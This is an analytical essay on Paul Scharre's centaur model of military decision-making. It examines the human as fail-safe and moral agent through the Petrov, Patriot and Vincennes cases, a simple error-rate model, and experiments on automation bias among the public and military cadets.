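# The human as fail-safe and moral agent in the centaur model of military decision-making

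## What is the centaur model of military decision-making?

The centaur model is a proposal for how humans and machines should share the work of using weapons. A human and a machine decide together whether to attack, with the human in charge. The human supplies judgement, and the machine supplies speed, precision and reliability. The name comes from the creature of Greek myth with a man's head and torso on a horse's body.

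The model's main author is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Sauer (2021), in *What degree of human involvement should there be*, credits him with leading the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre argued for the model in a 2016 law-journal article, "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation". He made the same case in a CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), and returned to it in a chapter of his book *Army of None* (2018).

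Scharre (2015) argued in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* that militaries should combine people and machines rather than choose between them. People are slower and more error-prone than machines, but he called machine intelligence "brittle" because a system can beat people at a narrow task and then fail badly when events go beyond what its programmers planned for. People cope much better with surprise and ambiguity. He pointed to chess, where teams of a human and a program for a time beat both humans and programs playing alone.

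Sparrow and Henschke (2023) criticize the centaur model in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, but they call it highly influential and see the same picture of humans leading machines in US Army and Navy plans for uncrewed vehicles. They expect many teams to take the opposite form, the "minotaur", in which the machine directs the humans.

### Autonomous weapons, loops and the law of war

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (that is, attacks) targets without further human intervention. Even a very sophisticated weapon is not autonomous in this sense if a person picks its target. Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, the transcript of a 2018 talk by Scharre, compares two weapons that attack radars. The first is a missile that a pilot fires after detecting an enemy radar, and it homes in on the radar's signal. Nobody can control the missile after launch, but a person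 chose that radar. The second is the Israeli Harpy drone, which can search over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours. The people who launch it need only think a radar is likely to be in the area. Scharre calls the homing missile semi-autonomous and the Harpy fully autonomous.

Writers on these weapons describe the human's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack. A human *on the loop* can interrupt attacks but need not approve them. A human *out of the loop* can do neither once the weapon is launched. If the human does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. Some weapons can switch between the two. The Phalanx gun on US warships normally needs a person's decision to fire, but it has a "full-auto" mode for attacks by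 more missiles than a crew could handle. Scharre said in 2018 that at least thirty countries had defensive systems of this general type.

Two rules of the law of war recur throughout the debate. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Applying distinction involves recognising what a thing or a person is, whereas applying proportionality involves weighing civilian lives against a military gain.

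Scharre pointed out in the Carnegie Council talk that neither rule requires a human to make the decision. Both concern effects on the battlefield. He thought the rules set a very high bar for an autonomous weapon in a crowded city, but that a military could already use one lawfully in some other settings, such as under the sea.

Because the written law does not clearly require human involvement, campaigners and many states have called for a standard that would. The standard is usually called *meaningful human control*. It holds that humans should keep real control over the use of force, but its content is much disputed. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, drew three components from what advocates said and how militaries already used weapons. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about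 the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make their control effective. By this account, a soldier who approves every attack on a screen that shows him almost nothing is in the loop but lacks meaningful control.

Others set the standard differently. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test with three other factors: time, geography and discernment. Deveraux (2026) thinks US policy should stop focusing on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and instead define human judgement across the whole course of an engagement. Scharre (2017), in *Remarks to UN on Autonomous Weapons*, wanted diplomats to work out why a human should be involved at all, and cared little whether they settled on the word "meaningful", "appropriate" or "necessary".

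### Three roles for the human

To answer that question, Scharre starts with what operators do today. His CNAS report distinguishes three roles, which one person may fill at the same time.

The human is an *essential operator* when the weapon cannot complete an attack accurately and effectively without a human, as when someone holds a laser on a target to guide a bomb. The human is a *moral agent* when making value judgements about whether force is appropriate, for instance whether the need to destroy a target outweighs the likely harm to civilians nearby. The human is a *fail-safe* when able to alter or halt the weapon's operation if it begins to fail, or if circumstances change and the attack is no longer appropriate.

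He illustrates this with an incident from the air war over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft had orders to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130 towards coordinates from the air operations centre. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon using the picture from a camera in its nose. The crew could not yet see a radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and they made out what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. When the crew's side reviewed the tape, nobody could find a radar, but they could clearly see the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church.

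Scharre finds all three roles here. The officer was an essential operator because the weapon needed him to steer it. He and his crew were moral agents because they judged that destroying the radar was not worth hitting a church, and they were fail-safes because they watched the weapon in flight and called off the attack. Scharre gives too little attention, though, to the fact that the weapon had not malfunctioned. It was flying where its operators had aimed it, and the most likely fault was in the coordinates. The officer was a fail-safe in the broader sense of Scharre's definition, someone who notices that the situation is not what the planners assumed. In such a case, the roles of fail-safe and moral agent are hard to separate.

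A person can fill some of these roles without filling the others. A bomb that follows GPS coordinates needs no steering, so the pilot who drops it is no longer an essential operator. If the bomb has a data link and the pilot can see the target shortly before impact, he can still judge the attack and abort it. Scharre gives civilian parallels. On an airliner, automation does most of the flying, and the pilots are there largely in case it fails. A life-support machine does the essential work of keeping a patient alive, while people decide whether to continue life support.

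As automation improves, Scharre expects the role of essential operator to go first, and he does not regret it, since a machine may well steer and aim better than a person. He thought the other two roles, moral agent and fail-safe, were far harder to automate, because people have moral and legal judgement, can bear responsibility, and can respond to events that nobody planned for. In *Army of None* he added that a machine would need major leaps in AI to take over either role, and that he saw none on the horizon. He has since become less sure of forecasts. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded conversation with Sparrow, he said that the progress of the previous year and a half to two years had particularly surprised him.

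Scharre gives a working rule for dividing the labour in *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, his War on the Rocks reply to an Air Force colonel who doubted that uncrewed fighters could replace crewed ones. Machines do the simple tasks that engineers can automate, and people make the decisions that depend on context. For example, an uncrewed aircraft would find possible targets, track them and send pictures to a person, who would make the final decision.

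One objection is that an enemy will jam the link between the human and the machine. Scharre answered that the link needs very little bandwidth. A single 12-kilobyte frame from a strike in Iraq is enough for a trained operator to tell a tank from a bus, and Scharre estimated in *Army of None* that a connection about as slow as a 1990s modem could carry one such frame every two seconds. A 15-kilobyte image was enough to identify the Serbian church. He conceded that images of this quality would not be good enough for finding and tracking individual people, so his answer works much better for a war against tanks and missile launchers than for one against insurgents.

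### The C-RAM gun

Scharre's main example of a centaur already in service is the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), which protects military bases from incoming rockets and shells. Radars and a computer control its Gatling gun.

The radars detect an incoming round and track it. Because friendly aircraft often fly over the same bases, the computer also marks out a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each aircraft, where the gun will not fire. It then presents the target to a human operator, who does no aiming but must check the target and press a button to authorise the engagement before the system will destroy the round. One operator quoted by Scharre described the job as a last check that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

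In theory, Scharre writes, the system could do all of this safely and lawfully by itself. Sparrow and Henschke attribute the human's presence to current doctrine, which requires an operator's authorisation to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Scharre goes further in *Army of None*, arguing that the human and the computer are complementary safeties. The computer tracks friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could, while the person can react to something nobody foresaw. An operator may well miss the first error but can then shut the gun down, whereas the automation may be unable to detect that it is shooting at the wrong things. Because someone must act before every engagement, a human is also responsible for each shot. Scharre considers this arrangement optimal in principle.

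The C-RAM illustrates the human's role as a fail-safe well, but their role as a moral agent only weakly. Its target is a projectile with nobody aboard, headed for people at the base, so whether to shoot it down is hardly a dilemma. The operator's two checks are questions of fact, and their moral role is essentially to answer for the shot if an aircraft was in the way. The C-RAM is also a defensive gun at a known location, so its work is far more predictable than that of a weapon sent to search for the enemy. Scharre calls it optimal based on its design, without comparing errors with and without the operator.

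Scharre admits that time limits this arrangement. If rounds arrive faster than a person can check them, the operator has to move from in the loop to on the loop, and he grants that control is then weaker. He still counts this as centaur warfighting, which Sparrow and Henschke think is a generous reading of what it means to be in charge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described a possible tipping point at which combat moves too fast for humans to respond and they drop out of the loop altogether. He found this frightening because nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

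### Two claims in one model

Scharre's model combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The *performance claim* is that a human and a machine working together make better decisions than either would alone. The *ethical claim* is that humans should make some decisions even if a machine would make them just as well.

He makes this distinction himself in the U.S. Army War College conversation. For some tasks, he says, people care only about accuracy and reliability, and if a machine proves the safer driver then perhaps people should let it drive. For others, we have to ask whether only humans should do them, however capable the machine. In remarks that CNAS (2016) published, he asked diplomats at the United Nations in April 2016 which decisions about lethal force we would still want a human to make, and why, if we had all the technology we could imagine. Hoffman (2018), in *Winter Isn't Coming,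 but HAL's Grandkids Are*, a review of *Army of None*, thought the book left open the similar question of whether engineers should build machines that make moral decisions if they could.

The performance claim and the ethical claim need different evidence. Researchers can test the performance claim by giving the same cases to people, machines and human-machine pairs, and counting the errors. The cases have to include strange and rare ones, because that is where the human is supposed to be useful, but these are also the hardest to collect. Results also go out of date, since a pair that outperforms this year's machine may not outperform the next. No such trial could establish the ethical claim. Its defenders need an argument that something is wrong or missing when a machine decides to kill, even if it picks the same targets that a conscientious officer would have picked. One can tell which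 claim someone is relying on by supposing a machine that never does worse than a person and asking whether the objection still applies.

The fail-safe role depends only on the performance claim. If operators do not catch failures, or cause more errors than they catch, there is no reason to keep them as fail-safes. The moral-agent role depends on both the performance claim and the ethical claim. Scharre writes that moral judgement is far harder to automate than steering, which is a claim about performance that a better machine could refute. He also writes that humans bear responsibility and accountability, a reason that might hold however well machines perform. The model is hardest to defend when a machine alone makes fewer mistakes than a human and machine together, because the two claims then conflict. Keeping the human would lead to more deaths, some of them probably civilian, and anyone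 who holds the ethical claim has to say how many additional deaths are acceptable.

In his War on the Rocks reply, Scharre also argues for keeping the human because many decisions in war depend on values and moral judgement and have no objectively right answer, meaning one that is correct whatever any person or group thinks. The contrary view is that war may pose no question that both has such an answer and is beyond a machine. If a question has a right answer, a good enough machine might find it, and if it has none, humans cannot claim the decision on the ground that they are better at getting it right.

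## How is a human supposed to act as a fail-safe?

The argument for a human fail-safe can hold even if machines are normally no worse than people. In his CNAS report, Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon can fight lawfully under most conditions, and asks what happens when something goes wrong. He thinks machines fail in more dangerous ways than people do, and that a person is well placed to cut such a failure short.

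He gives the operator a more limited role than the word "fail-safe" suggests. As with the C-RAM gun, the operator may well fail to prevent the first error, and is often there to stop it from being repeated.

### How machines fail

A brittle system can fail abruptly in conditions its programmers did not anticipate, with no outward sign that anything has changed. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. The networks generally identified objects as well as people did, but they labelled patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe how testers got similar systems to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. They conclude that a machine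 could outperform soldiers on average and still make a disastrous mistake that a human operator would have avoided.

Researchers deliberately searched for these mistakes, so the examples are little evidence of how often such errors happen in the field. They do show how different these errors can be from human ones, and in war the enemy will be searching for them too.

More testing helps only up to a point. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a program the length of the F-35 fighter's, which has over 20 million lines, would contain about 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless. But faults also arise when sound parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and engineers cannot test every combination. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the results "normal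 accidents". They are rare, but over enough time they are inevitable in complex systems where a failure in one part passes quickly to the next.

### One fault in every copy

When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had missed how crossing it would affect the software. Eight human pilots would not all have lost their ability to fly at the same moment.

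Scharre argues that identical machines share the same faults. Thousands of soldiers will make plenty of mistakes, but they are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. He repeats the warning in the slides for a 2018 briefing, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, where he also mentions the danger of a "runaway gun". An average error rate does not reflect the risk of simultaneous failures. A fleet of weapons could make fewer mistakes per year than the soldiers it replaced and still be more dangerous, if it made most of them in one afternoon against its own side.

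The same applies to hacking. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article from Dakota Digital Academy, argues that a cyberattack could corrupt a whole network of drones at once, whereas the attacks that some Afghan soldiers made on the American troops beside them did local damage and could not spread through an army. Scharre adds that people are harder to hack than machines. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces, or receives the coordinates of his own base as a target, can work out that something is wrong.

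### Harm before anyone reacts

A fault can do more harm the longer it runs. Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a system could do before a human corrects it. It rises with the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach, its rate of fire, and the delay before someone intervenes.

He illustrates this by imagining the same flawed radar-seeker in different weapons. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot chose. If it hits the wrong thing, the pilot can decline to fire another. A Harpy can also destroy only one target, but its hours of searching make it more likely to find a wrong one, and its operators may be unable to recall any others already in the air. He then imagines a drone that carries several missiles and stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours. Without supervision, it could fire at wrong targets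 until it ran out of missiles. If it had to send each target to a controller for approval, the controller could reject a wrong target, or at least stop the drone after its first bad shot.

Scharre's real-world example is the American Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, although people were involved in both engagements. Scharre argues that the crews still mattered because they halted the system once they saw that it was going wrong, and that a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more. He points out that a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 the day after the first shoot-down, as evidence that the fault behind it would have recurred. The F-16's pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. The incident supports his claim about recurrence, but it fits less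 well with his claim about the crews, since the pilot ended that encounter.

Scharre also compares the operator who approves each shot to a "circuit breaker" in a financial market. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, and trading algorithms at least worsened the fall. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices drop too fast. An operator's approval likewise separates each engagement from the next, so that one error cannot become many. But market circuit breakers are automatic, and engineers could limit a weapon in the same way, by capping how many shots it may fire, or for how long, before it shuts itself down. This would limit the damage without a human watching. A human is still needed to notice that a shot was wrong, because a weapon may be unable to detect this itself. The Patriot, for example, had no sensor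 that could detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft.

### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous human fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In the early hours of 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at an early-warning base near Moscow, responsible for reporting American missile launches. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) gives his own account. A siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, changed its alert to "missile strike" and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Petrov rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

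Petrov had information that the system did not use. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason for doubting the alert was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that he also knew the system was new and did not completely trust it. Even the strength of the alert bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that anything could have passed them all in those circumstances.

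Radar operators also told him that they had registered no missiles. But Physics Today notes that ground radar would have picked up incoming missiles only minutes later, so the lack of detections at the start would have been compatible with a real attack.

The cause was the kind of event Scharre has in mind when he calls machines brittle. Investigators traced the alarm to a satellite, Cosmos 1382. A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru suggests that, near the autumn equinox, the sun lined up with the American missile fields and the satellite, and the clouds reflected sunlight towards it. The Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep out natural background light, but according to the analysis, that angle helped produce the false signal that night.

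We know less than Petrov's reputation suggests about what would have happened if he had reported an attack. According to the BBC, retaliation would have been almost certain. Chatham House describes a smaller step, a "preliminary command" that would have readied the chain of command to pass on a launch order. Other officers stood between Petrov and any launch, and some might have had the same doubts. Scharre himself says we can only guess.

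The case shows that a person can catch a machine's error by using knowledge of the wider situation, but not how often people do. We remember Petrov because he was right, though he put the odds that night at 50-50. No real attack ever came to test whether he would also have dismissed a true warning, and his main reason, that there were too few missiles for a real attack, might have led him to do so. Scharre describes a 1995 alarm in which Russian radars picked up a single Norwegian research rocket. One missile made no sense as a full attack, but it could have been the prelude to one, a high-altitude burst meant to blind Russian satellites. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a warning of only a few missiles is false, but dangerous to make that a rule.

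Petrov's account also weakens the claim that different people fail in different ways. He said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. If so, their training had made them nearly as uniform as copies of a program. Differences between people protect against a repeated fault only if the institution preserves some of those differences.

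### What the role requires

For a person to do what Petrov did, at least four conditions must hold.

The operator needs time to intervene. Scharre compares two self-driving cars, each with a steering wheel and a brake. An attentive person in a slow car can stop it from hitting people, but giving the wheel to an inattentive person at motorway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control". Amoroso and Tamburrini expect control to become similarly illusory as weapons with a human on the loop get faster. Petrov had no fixed limit on how long he could think, although he knew that every second of delay left his leaders less time.

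The operator also needs information that does not come from the machine, because an operator who can check only the screen that displays an error cannot detect it. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, led officers to believe that a Soviet attack was under way, until separate early-warning radars showed otherwise. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lacked such a second source during the accident there that same year. A repair tag hid the light that would have revealed one closed valve, and the light for another valve, which had stuck open, was broken. The operators found the first problem after eight minutes and the second after two hours and twenty minutes. They were competent, but their instruments misled them, and some of their actions in the meantime were, in retrospect, wrong.

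The human also needs the authority to stop the machine and a working means of doing so. Petrov's authority was ambiguous. The decision was his, but protocol told him to base it on the computer's readouts, and he relied on other things. Scharre notes that crews of today's supervised defensive guns and missiles are usually beside the weapons and can physically disable them. A remote operator depends on software, which an enemy may have corrupted. If the link to the weapon fails, nobody can intervene, and the weapon does what its designers decided in advance. Scharre distinguishes weapons that then attack only targets a human has already approved ("fail-safe"), those that may also defend themselves ("fail-dangerous"), and those that may attack new targets on their own ("fail-deadly").

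Finally, the operator has to be willing to use that authority. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because agreeing with the machine is usually safer for the operator. Petrov said that nobody would have criticised him if he had passed the warning on. His superiors later reprimanded him, officially for mistakes in the logbook. Scharre wants training that makes operators exercise judgement and a culture that stresses their responsibility. Without these, he argues, the human is in the loop "in name only". Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, makes all of this harder.

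### When a human makes things worse

Even an operator who meets all four conditions will sometimes stop a machine that was right. Whether the operator is worth having depends on how these mistakes compare with the machine errors the operator catches.

Suppose that a machine proposes attacks and a human can veto them. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, the share of its proposals that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the human catches, and *v* the rate at which the human wrongly overrules a correct proposal. The pair goes wrong when the machine errs and the human misses it, or when the machine is right and the human overrules it. The pair's error rate is therefore

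*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*v*

In this example with invented numbers, a human catches 90% of a machine's errors (*c* = 0.9) and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct proposals (*v* = 0.01). The same human works first with a machine that errs 2% of the time, then with one that errs 0.2% of the time.

| Per 10,000 proposals | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 200 | 20 |
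| Machine errors the human misses | 20 | 2 |
| Correct proposals the human overrules | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors by the pair | 118 | about 102 |

With the first machine, the human cuts the error rate from 0.02 to about 0.012. With the second, the human raises it from 0.002 to about 0.010, five times the machine's rate alone. The human performs equally well in both cases, but the second machine leaves far fewer errors to catch and about as many correct proposals to overrule by mistake. With these values of *c* and *v*, the human reduces the total error rate only if the machine's own rate is above about 1.1%. To reduce it with the better machine, the human would have to overrule fewer than about one in 550 correct proposals.

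Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and they are not. In this example every machine error is a wrongful attack, and every human error is an attack wrongly withheld. Let *K* be the cost of a wrongful attack and *L* the cost of a wrongly withheld one. For each proposal, the human prevents *pc* wrongful attacks on average and adds (1 − *p*)*v* wrongly withheld ones, so the human is worth having when

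*K*/*L* > (1 − *p*)*v* / (*pc*)

For the better machine, the right-hand side is 0.00998 / 0.0018, or about 5.5, so the human is still worth keeping if killing the wrong people is more than about 5.5 times as bad as letting a legitimate target go. For the weaker machine, the threshold is only about 0.54.

Many people would put the ratio well above 5.5 for an air strike in a town. It is less obvious for a gun that protects a base from incoming rockets, where people may also die if the gun doesn't fire. The ratio is a value judgement, so although the fail-safe role rests on performance, nobody can say which arrangement performs better without making that judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini in effect assume a high ratio. They doubt that removing the human is compatible with the legal duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, because a human might have prevented some of the machine's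 mistakes. They count the errors that a human prevents but not the ones a human adds, which is reasonable only if withholding an attack does little harm by comparison.

The formula also treats *c* and *v* as fixed, but they change with the situation. Scharre notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds to move, a human partner adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. The formula also treats errors as independent, but a shared fault can cause many of them. If all twenty of the better machine's errors came from one fault, an operator who noticed the third could shut the weapon down and prevent the other seventeen. An operator whose screen made all twenty look right would miss every one. An average catch rate of 90% could therefore describe a person who reliably catches nine errors in ten, or one who completely stops nine disasters in ten and fails to stop the tenth at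 all.

The quantity that matters most, *p*, is very hard to know when failures are rare. Scharre imagines officials who learn that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on its own side, and who might well call it safe. In 2003 there were millions of possible encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, so a weapon with that failure rate could have caused hundreds of such incidents. Experts also disagree about these figures. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. With estimates that far apart, a human fail-safe could easily be worth having at one and not at the other. The human's rates, *c* and *v*, are easier to measure, because researchers can plant errors in a machine's output and count what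 people do.

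## Do people catch the machine's mistakes in practice?

Automation bias is the tendency most likely to defeat a human fail-safe. It leads operators to make errors of commission, in which they act on a recommendation that other evidence shows to be wrong, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are.

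### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of its classified report. According to the board, the system had classified one jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews thought they were firing at incoming missiles, and one crew had reason to think its own radar was the target.

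The battery's crew had very little time. A news report on the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reposted by the AI Incident Database, puts the Tornado about 16 miles away, a minute's flying time, as it descended rapidly towards its base in Kuwait. The jet's IFF ("identification friend or foe") device, which sends coded signals to friendly air defences, had failed. The two men aboard never knew, because a power failure had also knocked out the warning light. The battery detected a fast, descending object that sent no identifying signal, and the computer labelled it a missile.

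The board found that IFF had generally performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and that link was sometimes weak, so crews had little chance to check their radar picture against anyone else's. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

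An automatic protocol suited the heavy missile attacks that Patriot might have faced, but in 30 days of this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot mistakenly shot down two friendly jets, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two jets made up nearly one in five of these eleven engagements. A crew who knew only that the system rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile would badly underestimate how much to doubt an alarm.

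The Patriot crews' training had also left them less able to doubt the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews reported this as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. That is fair, but the automatic system had done its main job well. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Crews who questioned every alarm might have saved the jets but let a missile through.

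The case only partly supports Scharre's claim that the crews limited the damage by halting the system. The F/A-18 was lost more than a week after the Tornado. Although the system made a different misclassification each time, the first loss had not made the remaining crews wary enough to prevent the second.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper on military trust in AI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and substituted their own wrong judgement.

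The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming to attack them. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it was descending.

Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes case as an example of algorithm aversion. It might be better to call it a failure to take in what the machine showed, since crew members who misread or misreported a display did not weigh its output and reject it. Either way, the case is a problem for the fail-safe argument. The simple error formula assumed that a human who wrongly overrules a machine only withholds an attack that should have gone ahead, but the Vincennes crew acted against correct data and killed 290 civilians. A human who can start an attack as well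 as veto one can cause the worst kind of error, a wrongful attack, as well as prevent it.

Accidents like these are a poor guide to how often people miss the machine's errors, because there is no inquiry when an operator catches one. We have to look at experiments to estimate the rate.

### Advice from an algorithm or a robot

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most test rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after participants answered, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the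 adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the instructions described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched to the AI's answer depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

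The study was large, but it measured how often people switched answers, which includes people who corrected a mistake after good advice. The participants were also bad at the task. In practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5, and it is sensible to take advice if you are more or less guessing. The survey dates from 2022, so it records how the public responded to AI advice before chatbots became common.

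Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were flying an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one with a symbol that marked it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

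In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. Their first answers were right 72% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but accuracy fell to 54% and 41% when the robot disagreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds 65% of the time even with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

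The robot also did harm when it agreed with participants. They kept their answer about 98% of the time and felt about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement was no evidence that they were right. A second opinion that repeats an operator's mistake can remove the doubt that might have led to a correction.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust AI, and suggest that participants might have inferred that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. That expects too much of them. A robot as accurate as the participants in the first experiment would have agreed with them in about 60% of trials, or 7 of the 12, and the random robot agreed in about 6. Participants could not have told the two apart in 12 trials without feedback on which answers were right, and the researchers gave none. The result still matters for the fail-safe role,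 because a drone operator may also never learn whether a past strike hit the right people. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and that later work should test people with relevant expertise.

### Cadets and officers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

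The cadets did much better. In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough information to check the advice, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. If we count only the trials in which it was wrong, and adjust for differences such as age and sex, the estimates are about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

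Participants could also let a machine's mistake through without switching answers, if they were wrong from the start and the AI confirmed their answer. Combining the switching rates with accuracy in the practice rounds gives a rough estimate of how many wrong recommendations each group caught, assuming people were about as accurate in the test.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
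| Correct in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 8% | 18% |
| Gave the right answer despite wrong advice (rough estimate) | 69% | 34% |

The cadets are 35 percentage points ahead, about 10 from resisting the AI and 25 from being better at recognising aircraft in the first place. The assumption is generous, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the split suggests that skill at the underlying task matters more than scepticism about machines.

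Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice. The cadets received AI advice in 44% of rounds, which would be about 520 of their 1,180 easier rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis.

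*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long experience with a machine makes people less open to its influence. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a realistic command-centre simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 49% of those with the robot changed their judgement, as did 48% of those with the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 who had changed their judgement changed it again. The cadets were therefore still open to the robot's influence after three months, though no more than to a person's. The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so the experiment does not show cadets missing an error.

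There is less evidence about serving officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members' trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. These surveys measured attitudes, and an officer who says he trusts only well-tested systems may still miss an error when he is tired.

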